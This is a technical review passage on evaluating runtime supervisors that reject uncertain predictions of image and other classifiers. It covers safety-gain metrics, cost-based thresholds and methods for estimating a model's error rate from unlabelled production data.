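Weiss and Tonella tested supervisors on four image classification tasks in 2021: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), European traffic signs, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each task had both ordinary and corrupted test images. The uncertainty scores came from the softmax output of a single network, from Monte Carlo dropout with up to 100 repeated predictions, or from deep ensembles of up to 50 networks. For ImageNet they used existing networks, which ruled out ensembles. They set thresholds for false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on ordinary validation data. In 2022 they reran all the experiments and added Flipout, a method that replaces a network's fixed weights with probability distributions.

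Supervised accuracy was generally at least as high as the accuracy of the model alone, and usually much higher. On ordinary digits, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms, the softmax supervisor raised accuracy from 97% to nearly 100% while accepting 88% of inputs. No method came first on every dataset and threshold. Among the 15 combinations of method and score in the 2022 study, ensembles with the variation ratio (the share of networks that disagree with the final answer) had the best average rank by S_1. Flipout ranked worst, and plain softmax did about as well as dropout, although it has less theoretical support.

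Part of the variation ratio's lead may come from its threshold. An ensemble of 50 networks can produce only about 50 different values of this score, so developers often can't get the false alarm rate they want. On ordinary digits, the reported accuracy and acceptance rate imply a false alarm rate of about 4%, when the target was 10%. Its competitors ran at the stricter 10% setting, and S_1 favours lenient supervisors.

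On corrupted digits, the model alone was right 76% of the time. The softmax supervisor, set for a 10% false alarm rate, accepted only 49% of the images, and the model was right on 96% of those. This gives an S_1 of 0.65, compared with 0.86 without a supervisor. For 10,000 such images, these figures imply that the supervisor reduces the number of errors the system acts on from 2,400 to about 200, but also rejects about 2,900 of the 7,600 correct predictions, a false alarm rate of 38%.

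The choice of β matters a lot when comparing two uncertainty scores from the same ensemble. On the corrupted digits, at the same 10% setting, the variation ratio gave 91% accuracy at 65% acceptance. Mutual information, another measure of disagreement among the networks, gave 98% at 42%. The variation ratio has the higher S_1, 0.76 to 0.59. But in 10,000 images it lets through about 590 errors, compared with about 80 for mutual information, while rejecting about 2,300 fewer images. If an undetected error is more than about five times as bad as a rejection, mutual information is the better choice.

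The first guideline in Weiss and Tonella's 2022 study is "Use a supervisor, as it is always effective", but the experiments support a much narrower claim. Supervised accuracy rises whenever the supervisor rejects wrong predictions even slightly more often than correct ones, so a rise doesn't establish that the rejections were worthwhile. Their advice that developers keep evaluating the supervisor on their own system in production, since no method was best everywhere, has held up better. The experiments covered only image classifiers and don't indicate which score would suit a language model.

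### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The S-score counts every undetected error alike, whether a car misses a pedestrian on the road or one on the pavement. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start instead from what happens to the whole system after a prediction. They define two return functions. The safety return R_S(x) adds up how safe the situation is at each moment after the prediction on x, until the end of the run. The mission return R_M(x) adds up the system's progress towards its goal over the same period. An evaluator then compares the model alone, the model with its supervisor, and an imaginary model that is always right, averaging over all inputs:

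Safety Gain = average of [R_S(with supervisor) − R_S(model alone)]

Residual Hazard = average of [R_S(perfect model) − R_S(with supervisor)]

Availability Cost = average of [R_M(model alone) − R_M(with supervisor)]

Nobody can compute the full future of a real car, so evaluators approximate the returns on a labelled dataset. The simplest version for a classifier sets R_S to 0 when the system acts on a wrong prediction and to 1 otherwise. It sets R_M to 0 when the supervisor rejects a correct prediction and to 1 otherwise. For the 10,000-input example, this gives:

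- Safety Gain = 350 / 10,000 = 0.035
- Residual Hazard = 150 / 10,000 = 0.015
- Availability Cost = 950 / 10,000 = 0.095

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to 0.05, the model's error rate. By definition, R_S(with supervisor) cancels in the sum, leaving the average of R_S(perfect model) − R_S(model alone). That difference is the hazard of the model without a supervisor. The supervisor affects how much of this hazard is removed, but not the total.

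With these simple returns, the three measures are versions of existing metrics. Safety Gain divided by the error rate is recall, and Availability Cost divided by the share of correct predictions is the false alarm rate. Residual Hazard is the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues. The simple version also counts no loss for the 350 justified rejections, although the fallback runs each time. The method's advantage is that an evaluator can use more realistic returns.

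### When errors do unequal harm

Guerin and colleagues consider a car that reads road signs. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is a small error, but mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit could kill someone. Suppose 450 of the 500 errors in the example are minor and 50 are severe, and a minor error does one fiftieth of the harm of a severe one. The supervisor catches 340 minor errors and 10 severe ones. Another supervisor with the same number of false alarms catches 155 minor errors and 45 severe ones.

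| | Errors caught | Safety Gain, equal harm | Safety Gain, unequal harm | Residual Hazard, unequal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the example | 350 | 0.035 | 0.0017 | 0.0042 |
| Rival | 200 | 0.020 | 0.0048 | 0.0011 |

If all errors count equally, the first supervisor is clearly better. If some errors are more harmful than others, it removes 28% of the hazard and the second removes 82%. Uncertainty scores could plausibly behave like the first supervisor, because they measure how likely an error is but not how harmful it would be. For example, two speed limit signs look alike, so the uncertainty score is likely to be high when a network confuses them, although that mistake matters least.

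The harm also depends on what the rest of the system does. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes running the same scenario with and without the supervisor, then counting the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Guerin and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They corrupted the camera image in 12 ways over 53 runs. Their supervisor checked image contrast and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. When it raised an alarm, the car stopped.

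This supervisor looked excellent when scored frame by frame on the detector's errors, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of only 0.065. When scored on accidents, it had a Safety Gain of 0.075, a Residual Hazard of 0.075 and an Availability Cost of 0.800. It prevented about half of the accidents, but the car spent 80% less of its time moving. A false alarm lost one frame under the first scoring, but in the simulation it ended the journey. The gain is uncertain because there were only about eight accidents, but the loss of availability is far too large to be due to chance.

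A false alarm can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that must find an emergency landing site in a city. If the supervisor rejects every candidate site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The Safety Gain was 0.805 when scored on bad sites rejected, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone would come down. On some images it was negative because the supervisor had rejected the only good site.

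Changing what counts as harm can change how supervisors rank. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested five supervisors on dashcam photographs. They first counted every object the car's detector missed as harm, and then only missed cars directly ahead. On the first count, random rejection had the highest Safety Gain, 0.20, and a neural network had 0.03. On the second, the neural network had the highest, 0.0048, but its Availability Cost was 0.77. The researchers' own supervisor, a set of readable if-then rules, had a Safety Gain of exactly 0 on the second count and an Availability Cost of 0.03. They concluded that their supervisor can enhance safety, but a Safety Gain of zero on the dangerous errors doesn't support that.

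Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard should be the same for every supervisor of the same model on the same images. In the first comparison by Salvi and colleagues, the sum varies from 0.40 to 0.47, so the five supervisors don't seem to have been tested under identical conditions. This is another reason to be cautious about these figures. Readers can run the same check on the sum in any paper that reports both measures.

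### Three kinds of supervisor on one runway detector

In April 2026 Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the simple version of the three measures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their model looks for the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, and it was wrong on 20.2% of them. This error rate is high partly because they demanded a close match between the predicted and true outline of the runway. They added three supervisors, each aimed at a different source of error:

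- The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the approach for which the engineers designed the system.
- The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks inside the network and compares its internal values with those from correct detections in training.

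Uncertainty scores belong to the OMS family, but the researchers used a different technique from that family. The first three columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Share of images rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
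| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the model got wrong, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Dario and colleagues note that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. They also say availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

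The monitors seem less useful when judged by precision. Random rejection would have a precision of 20.2%, the model's error rate, and the ODD and OOD monitors barely improve on that. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch 41% of the errors, and the three monitors together catch 48%. Their nearly additive gains are also weak evidence of their value, because three monitors that rejected images at random and independently would produce the same pattern. Only the OMS monitor is clearly better than random rejection. It catches nearly twice as many errors as chance and raises the accuracy of accepted predictions from 79.8% to 81.9%. Adding the other two quadruples the rejections but raises accuracy only to 82.3%.

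The ODD and OOD monitors might still be useful in conditions that the test set lacked, and the researchers tested the OOD monitor on images with added blur, fog, noise and brightness. Its Residual Hazard often fell to zero, although in five of the 15 corrupted conditions this was because the monitor rejected every image. Rejecting every image is right when noise is so heavy that the model fails on 82% of them. But with moderate fog, the monitor rejected 79% of images even though the model was wrong on only 26%.

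On the noisiest images, the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting nearly half of the correct predictions. This is probably because it examines the runways that the network has detected, so it has nothing to examine when noise keeps the network from detecting any. Supervisors that depend on the model's output may be weakest when the model fails completely.

### When a supervisor pays

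A supervisor is worth using when the harm it avoids exceeds the cost of its false alarms and of running the fallback. H is the harm from acting on one wrong prediction, and F is the cost of running the fallback once, in the same unit. We assume for now that the fallback always gets the right answer. The table gives the cost of three policies over the 10,000 inputs, both in terms of H and F and for an example in which an error costs $50 and a review costs $2.

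| Policy | Cost | With H = $50 and F = $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use every prediction | 500H | $25,000 |
| Use the supervisor | 150H + 1,300F | $10,100 |
| Send every input to the fallback | 10,000F | $20,000 |

Here the supervisor saves $14,900, before the cost of building and running it. If a review costs $20 instead, the total with the supervisor rises to $33,500 and the operator should switch it off.

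In general, the supervisor beats the model alone when H × caught errors > F × rejections, or equivalently when its precision exceeds F / H. In the example, this holds if H is more than 3.7 times F. Once H is more than 58 times F, sending everything to the fallback is better still, because one in 58 accepted predictions is wrong. The supervisor is therefore the best of the three policies when an error is between 3.7 and 58 times as bad as a fallback.

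The width of this range is a good measure of a supervisor's value. For the three runway monitors together, the range is only 4.2 to 5.6. Random rejection has no such range, because whenever rejecting some inputs at random is better than rejecting none, rejecting all of them is better still.

Real fallbacks make mistakes too. Suppose the reviewer overlooks 20% of the wrong predictions and overturns 2% of the correct ones. With the supervisor, this adds 70 + 19 = 89 errors and brings the total to $14,550, still well below the $25,000 cost of using the model alone. Sending everything to the reviewer would now cost more than either, at $34,500.

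A supervisor that passes this test may still have the wrong threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would reject another 1,000 inputs, 30 of them errors. That would cost $2,000 in reviews and save $1,500 in harm, a net loss of $500, even though overall precision would be 16.5%, well above the required 4%. The cost comparison has to hold for each input, not just on average. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general solution, which is to reject an input when the expected loss from using the prediction exceeds the cost of rejecting it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when all errors cost the same, this becomes a rule Chow published in 1970. With the costs above, the supervisor should reject any prediction with more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

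If developers knew the true chance that each prediction is correct, they could set the threshold with Chow's rule and wouldn't need the false alarm method. A well-calibrated score could replace that chance, but calibration on nominal data may not hold after a distribution shift. In practice, developers can set the threshold from false alarms, as Weiss and Tonella do, and then use the cost rule to check whether the resulting supervisor is worth using.

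Putting a figure on H can be as hard as estimating the error rate. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried asking the people affected. They described correct and incorrect decisions by a hate speech detector to 160 social media users and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each. Users could answer with any number, so they could rate one decision as three times as bad as another. If a wrong decision is γ times as bad as a correct one is good, the system should accept only predictions with a confidence of at least γ / (γ + 1). In the dollar example, a correct decision saves a $2 review and a wrong one loses a net $48, so γ is 24 and the minimum confidence is 96%, which agrees with Chow's rule.

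The users minded more when the system flagged an innocent post than when it missed a hateful one, so the two kinds of error need different thresholds. The platform's owners might well give different answers, since they pay the moderators. For users, the main harm of a rejection is that a possibly hateful post stays visible until someone reviews it. All three detectors that Lammerts and colleagues tested also needed much higher confidence thresholds on posts from an unfamiliar source than on posts like their training data.

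The cost rule is convenient when labels are scarce because the 150 missed errors cost the same with or without the supervisor, so they cancel out of the comparison. To decide whether to keep the supervisor, an operator needs H, F and the supervisor's precision, which depends only on rejected predictions. If the fallback is human review, reviewers label those predictions as part of their normal work. The operator can compare two supervisors for the same model in the same way, provided that reviewers label everything either one rejects. The operator still needs to know about missed errors for other decisions, such as whether the system is safe enough to run or whether people should check every case.

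## What unlabelled production data can and cannot show

Without labels, an operator can still see every uncertainty score and every decision to accept or reject. Comparing these with the scores and decisions on validation data takes very little work and often gives the first sign of a problem. Estimating the number of errors from a difference requires further assumptions, which the operator can't fully test without labels.

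### Rejection rates and score distributions

The rejection rate r is the share of all inputs that the supervisor rejects, which is 13% in the 10,000-input example. If nothing has changed since testing, r will lie between about 12.3% and 13.7% in 95% of batches of 10,000 inputs, and between about 10% and 16% in 95% of batches of 500. A rate of 19% therefore almost certainly indicates a real change, even in a batch of 500.

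The rejection rate depends on only one point of the score distribution, so it's worth comparing the rest too, for example by counting the inputs above several scores. If many inputs that used to score close to zero now scored just below the threshold, the rejection rate would still be 13%, but a further small change could push them all over it.

Neither comparison measures errors. A new camera may make every image slightly darker and raise the scores without causing any wrong predictions. Errors can also increase while the inputs and scores stay the same, as in real concept drift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs such a case by randomly changing some of the correct answers.

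### From the rejection rate to an error rate

Every rejection is either a caught error or a false alarm. If e is the model's error rate, then:

r = recall × e + false alarm rate × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (r − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the correct error rate. The operator needs only r from production, since the other two numbers come from the labelled test data.

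Suppose that r rises to 19%. The formula gives an error rate of 0.09 / 0.60 = 15%, three times the old rate, and the supervisor misses 450 errors in every 10,000 inputs. But this assumes that recall and the false alarm rate have not changed. If the error rate is still 5% and the false alarm rate has risen to 16.3%, the supervisor also rejects 19% of inputs (350 wrong predictions and 1,550 correct ones) and misses 150 errors, as before. We cannot distinguish these cases using any unlabelled count, so we cannot tell whether the model or the threshold needs attention.

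The estimate depends on which rates are held constant. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often rare failures occur, multiplies the share of flagged cases by precision and divides by recall. This also gives a failure rate of 5% on the original example, but 7.3% when the rejection rate is 19%. The table lists four estimates from the same observation.

| Rates assumed to be unchanged since testing | Error rate at r = 19% | Missed errors in 10,000 inputs |
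|---|---|---|
| Recall and false alarm rate | 15% | 450 |
| Recall and precision | 7.3% | 219 |
| Precision and supervised accuracy | 6.5% | 140 |
| Recall and error rate | 5% | 150 |

A steady rejection rate is also inconclusive. If the error rate triples to 15% while recall falls from 70% to 30%, the supervisor rejects 450 wrong predictions and 850 correct ones out of 10,000 inputs. The rejection rate is still 13%, but the supervisor now misses 1,050 errors instead of 150.

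Counts at a second threshold can expose a wrong assumption. Suppose that on test data a higher threshold would reject 40% of the errors and 3% of the correct predictions. If the error rate were now 15% and these shares hadn't changed, about 8.6% of production inputs would score above that threshold. If the actual share is 5%, at least one of the assumed rates is wrong, and the operator should discard the estimate. A share of 8.6% wouldn't confirm the estimate, though, because correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs can get the same scores as errors did on the test data.

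Small changes in the false alarm rate also change the estimate a lot, because most predictions are correct. With r at 13%, a false alarm rate of 11% instead of 10% lowers the estimated error rate from 5% to 3.4%, and a rate of 9% raises it to 6.6%. A weak supervisor makes the estimate noisier, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false alarm rate. If recall is 30% instead of 70%, that difference falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which triples the effect of random variation in r.

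The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, applied it to detectors of unfamiliar images. They estimated what share of a stream was unfamiliar, then averaged the model's accuracy on familiar images and on a labelled set of unfamiliar ones, weighted by their estimated shares. On pictures from wildlife cameras, the model was right about 90% of the time for familiar cameras and 31% for others, so a stream with equal numbers of each should have an accuracy of about 60%.

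In simulated streams from five datasets, the accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. They were often far closer to the true accuracy than the validation accuracy was when shifts were frequent, but usually no closer when shifts were rare. The method also depends on the unfamiliar images being like the labelled ones. A model that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images succeeded on 71% and 74% of images from two outside collections, but on only 33% from a third. Even with a perfect detector, an operator who had measured only the first two would expect an accuracy above 70% on images like the third.

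### Estimating recall from error probabilities

If the uncertainty score is a calibrated probability of error, the operator can estimate recall directly. NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance without Ground Truth*, a page by a monitoring software company, describes the general method. A prediction with a 90% chance of being right counts as 0.9 of a correct prediction and 0.1 of a wrong one. The operator adds up these fractions to fill in a table of outcomes like the one for the 10,000-input example, then calculates any rate from it.

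For a supervisor, with p for each input's probability of error:

expected recall = sum of p over rejected inputs / sum of p over all inputs

Suppose five inputs have error probabilities p = 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the supervisor rejects the first two. The rejected inputs contain 0.9 of the 1.0 expected errors, so the expected recall is 90%. The three accepted inputs contain the other 0.1, so the expected supervised accuracy is about 97%.

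But suppose the last input is of a kind the model has never seen, and its true probability of error is 0.5 instead of 0.02. The expected number of errors is then 1.48, so recall is 0.9 / 1.48 = 61% and supervised accuracy is 81%. The operator still sees 0.02 and calculates 90% recall and 97% accuracy. The supervisor accepted the input because of its low score, and the estimate uses the same score, so both miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

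The circularity can hide a complete failure. Suppose the scores in the 10,000-input example are perfectly calibrated on test data, with an average p of 26.9% for rejected inputs and 1.7% for accepted ones. A shift then destroys all connection between the scores and the errors, but the spread of scores stays the same and the error rate stays at 5%. The estimated recall is still 70%, and the estimated error rate is still correct. But the supervisor is rejecting 13% of inputs at random, so its true recall is 13%.

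A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) treats each missing label as a biased coin toss with probability p. Repeating the tosses many times gives a range of possible recalls. For the 10,000 inputs, with the average probabilities above, 95% of these recalls would lie between about 66% and 74%. That range accounts for chance in the tosses but not for errors in the probabilities, so it would be just as narrow after the shift that reduced true recall to 13%.

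Probabilities that are right on average can still give the wrong estimate of recall. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on imbalanced classes are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a model makes 500 errors, 300 of them among its predictions of rare classes. Its probabilities imply the correct total, but place 400 errors among the rare-class predictions and 100 elsewhere. If the supervisor rejects exactly the rare-class predictions, its estimated recall is 80% and its true recall is 60%.

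The MOVAL method reduces this bias by adjusting confidence separately for each class, so that the estimates match the true results for that class on labelled validation data. It can then estimate recall and precision for each class as well as overall accuracy. In tests on six tasks with 6,572 combinations of data and conditions, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods on real-world classification and more than 50% lower on image segmentation. The experiments assessed models, not supervisors, and the corrections for each class still have to hold in production.

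### Estimating the model's accuracy

Several other methods estimate only the model's accuracy. They can't show whether the supervisor catches the model's errors, although a large fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to check.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence. If its highest class probability averages 92% over a batch, the estimated accuracy is 92%. This estimate is reliable only if the model stays calibrated after the data shifts, and networks often remain confident on inputs they get wrong.

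Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the order of the scores and not their face value:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled validation data, say 5%.
2. Find the confidence level that 5% of the validation inputs fall below.
3. In production, take the share of inputs below that level as the estimated error rate.

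ATC is in effect a rejection-rate monitor with a threshold chosen so that, on validation data, the number of inputs below it equals the number of errors the model makes. Some inputs below the threshold are classified correctly, and an equal number above it are classified incorrectly. The method assumes that these two counts will remain equal in production.

ATC may underestimate the error rate even under a simple shift. Suppose that 250 of the 500 errors in the example fall below the confidence threshold, along with 250 correct predictions. If the error rate rises to 15% and the same shares of wrong and correct predictions still fall below the threshold, there will be 750 errors and 224 correct predictions below it. ATC then estimates the error rate at 9.7%, about two thirds of the true rate.

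Garg and colleagues tested ATC on shifts that included corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method, including ATC, can work for every kind of shift.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, found a kind of data shift under which average thresholded confidence (ATC) fails. They estimated the error rates of networks that separate radar echoes of ships and buoys from those of waves. Rougher seas change the echoes, and a network may then classify nearly everything as waves with high confidence. Average confidence treats the network's predictions as the correct labels, so the estimated error rate stays low.

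Their alternative, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), uses the proportions of the classes in the labelled data. To estimate the error rate on a batch of unlabelled echoes, it does the following:

1. Make a list of labels, one per echo, in the same proportions as in the labelled data.
2. Pair each echo with one label so that the total mismatch between the network's probabilities and the labels is as small as possible.
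3. Take the average mismatch as the estimated error rate.

Suppose half of the labelled echoes came from targets, and the network now predicts "waves" with 95% confidence for all ten echoes in a batch. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. POT has to pair five of the echoes with the label "target", at a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the other five with "waves", at 0.05 each. The average mismatch is 50%, which is the correct error rate if five of the echoes are targets. If none are, the network has made no errors, but POT still estimates 50% because it assumes that class proportions haven't changed.

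A second version, TPOT, uses the share of mismatches above a threshold instead of their average. As in ATC, the threshold is set on validation data so that this share equals the true error rate.

The methods were tested on 71 groups of echoes, collected hourly off the Chinese coast over three days in 2022. Eight detectors were each trained on one group and tried on the other 70. To stop easy cases from dominating, the estimation error was averaged within each interval of true error rate, and then across the intervals. The table gives the results in percentage points.

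| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| ATC, better of two versions | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average confidence and ATC did worst when the detector was failing badly, and they overestimated its performance. POT and TPOT did far better, but the setting probably suited them. Two of the targets were buoys that stay in place, so class proportions may have changed little over the three days. In fraud detection, a change in those proportions may be what worries an operator. Zang and colleagues also left confidence optimal transport, an earlier method that POT closely resembles, out of the comparison.

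Predictions concentrated in a few classes can be a useful warning in other settings too. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 signals that need no labels. Signals that combined confidence with the spread of predictions over the classes generally tracked accuracy best, because a model can be very confident while predicting only a few of its classes. Severe class imbalance weakens such signals, because a model that nearly always predicts "honest" may be working perfectly if 99% of transactions are honest.

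Adding a second model can also reduce circularity. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. Its method, FRAP, combines CLIP's predictions with those of the model under test, then measures how well the tested model's own predictions agree with the combination. The two sources aren't fully independent, because FRAP first rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test.

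FRAP's estimates differed from the true error rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points across 18 test datasets. The next best method, a thresholded version of confidence optimal transport, was off by 6.7 points. Many of the benchmark shifts were severe, so the estimates may be closer under milder ones, but with an average error of six or seven points, they cannot show whether a supervisor has raised accuracy from 95% to 98%.

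### Detecting that the model has got worse

It is easier to detect a decline than to measure accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm called D3M on the idea that models which agree on familiar data tend to disagree where they are likely to fail. It has three stages:

1. **Train.** The developers train the model with a last layer that represents many plausible versions of itself instead of one fixed set of weights.
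2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar inputs, draw many alternative sets of predictions from this layer, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. They repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy.** The system calculates the same maximum for a batch of production inputs, and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values.

The last number sets the false alarm rate, which is 10% per batch if the data hasn't changed. The mathematical guarantees for an idealised version of D3M assume that the correct answer for any input is the same in production as in training, so they don't cover real concept drift, such as new methods of fraud.

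The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to harm accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of a set of small photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. They compared it with several alternatives, including Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the original training data and extra training in production. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, by batch size.

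| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Fifty unlabelled inputs were therefore nearly always enough for the tissue slides but not for the other two. D3M was also unstable on the heart data, where its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs with different random seeds.

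Another experiment tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes in the data. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell on records from later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the drop.

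D3M tests the model, not the supervisor, so an alarm doesn't show whether the supervisor is rejecting the extra errors. D3M also provides less independent evidence if the supervisor's score measures disagreement, as with a deep ensemble, because the alternative versions of the model may all make the same mistake.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, put the burden of proof the other way round. D3M assumes that the model is working until there is evidence of a decline. The Suitability Filter instead requires evidence that accuracy is no more than a chosen margin below its level on test data. It works as follows:

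1. Compute 12 signals from the model's output for each input, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two classes.
2. On separate labelled data, fit a logistic regression that turns these signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.
3. Average this probability over the labelled test data and over the unlabelled production data.
4. Run a statistical test of whether the production average is lower by no more than the margin. If the test succeeds, the verdict is "suitable"; otherwise it is "inconclusive".

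The researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin set to zero, so that any fall in accuracy should have prevented approval. The filter never approved the model in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy on the new data was more than 3 percentage points lower, but it occasionally did when the fall was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, it approved the model over 80% of the time. On satellite images from later years or other regions, 91.9% of its decisions were correct.

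These results are good, but the limit on wrong approvals is guaranteed only if the estimated probabilities of being correct are accurate on average in production, or if the operator knows how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues propose measuring this error on a small labelled sample and adjusting the margin. They designed the filter for covariate shift and state that it doesn't address other types of shift.

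Like D3M, the filter evaluates the whole model. An operator could in principle check whether supervised accuracy has fallen by applying the same test only to accepted inputs. This would be circular, because the 12 signals include several of the most common uncertainty scores.

### What label-free data can identify

All of these methods have to assume something about how production differs from testing, and collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't remove that need. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, the test data and the production inputs determine accuracy in production only if they also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each input.

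A small example illustrates the problem. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection in everyone who coughs. Of 1,000 patients in the test data, 100 are infected, and 80 of those cough. Of the 900 others, 180 cough. The model makes 180 + 20 = 200 errors, a rate of 20%. In production, 440 of 1,000 patients cough instead of 260. There are two natural explanations:

- The infection has spread, but infected and healthy people are each as likely to cough as before. This is label shift, also called prior probability shift. The figures then imply 400 infected patients, and the model makes 120 + 80 = 200 errors, still 20%.
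- More people with coughs are coming to the clinic, but a person with a cough is as likely to be infected as before. This is covariate shift. Only about 135 of the 440 are infected, and the model makes about 320 errors, or 32%.

The unlabelled data is the same in both cases, but the operator can calculate the error rate if they know that only the infection rate has changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for a population with several groups. The operator takes the model's error rates for infected and healthy people from the labelled data, estimates the new infection rate from the unlabelled data, and combines them. Under covariate shift, the operator can instead give more weight to the kinds of labelled cases that have become more common, if the labelled data includes every kind of input seen in production.

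The same choice explains why the estimates at a 19% rejection rate differed. Inverting the rejection rate assumes that right and wrong predictions keep their score distributions and only their proportions change, which is a form of label shift. Using calibrated error probabilities assumes that a given score carries the same risk as before, which is the equivalent of covariate shift. The first assumption gives an error rate of 15%, while the second gives 6.5% if the average risk among rejected inputs and among accepted ones is unchanged.

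*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible answers, such as three possible diagnoses, that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Han, Qu and colleagues wanted this to hold separately for every class, so that good results on common diseases couldn't hide failures on rare ones. Under unrestricted shift, where both the inputs and the correct answers for them may change in any way, labelled test data and unlimited unlabelled production inputs don't determine how long the lists need to be.

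The proof compares two worlds with identical production inputs. In the first, a disease appears only in type B images. In the second, it also appears in type A images, for which the model assigns it a low probability. A method that uses no labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it must treat them alike. To be reliable in the second world, it has to list the disease for many type A images, and those entries are useless in the first.

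Unlabelled counts alone cannot determine a supervisor's recall. Suppose the model is right about a group of inputs in one scenario and wrong about the same inputs in another. The supervisor receives the same inputs in both, so it makes the same decisions and produces the same unlabelled counts, even though its recall differs. To be sure of catching the errors in the second scenario, it must also flag those inputs in the first, where they are false alarms.

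This is a worst-case result, and Han and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean label-free methods fail on every shift. They name three assumptions under which guarantees are still possible: covariate shift, label shift, and a limit on how much more common any combination of input and answer can become. In the 10,000-input example, if no combination has become more than twice as common as in testing, the missed errors can at most double, from 150 to 300. But unlabelled data can't confirm that this limit holds, because it shows how common the inputs are but not which answers go with them.

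### Back-testing an estimate on labelled shifts

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which replaces labels with a second model that predicts the deployed model's errors, warns that good results on the training distribution don't show that the alarm will be reliable in production. An operator can get better evidence by running the method on labelled data from other conditions with the labels hidden, then comparing its estimates with the actual errors.

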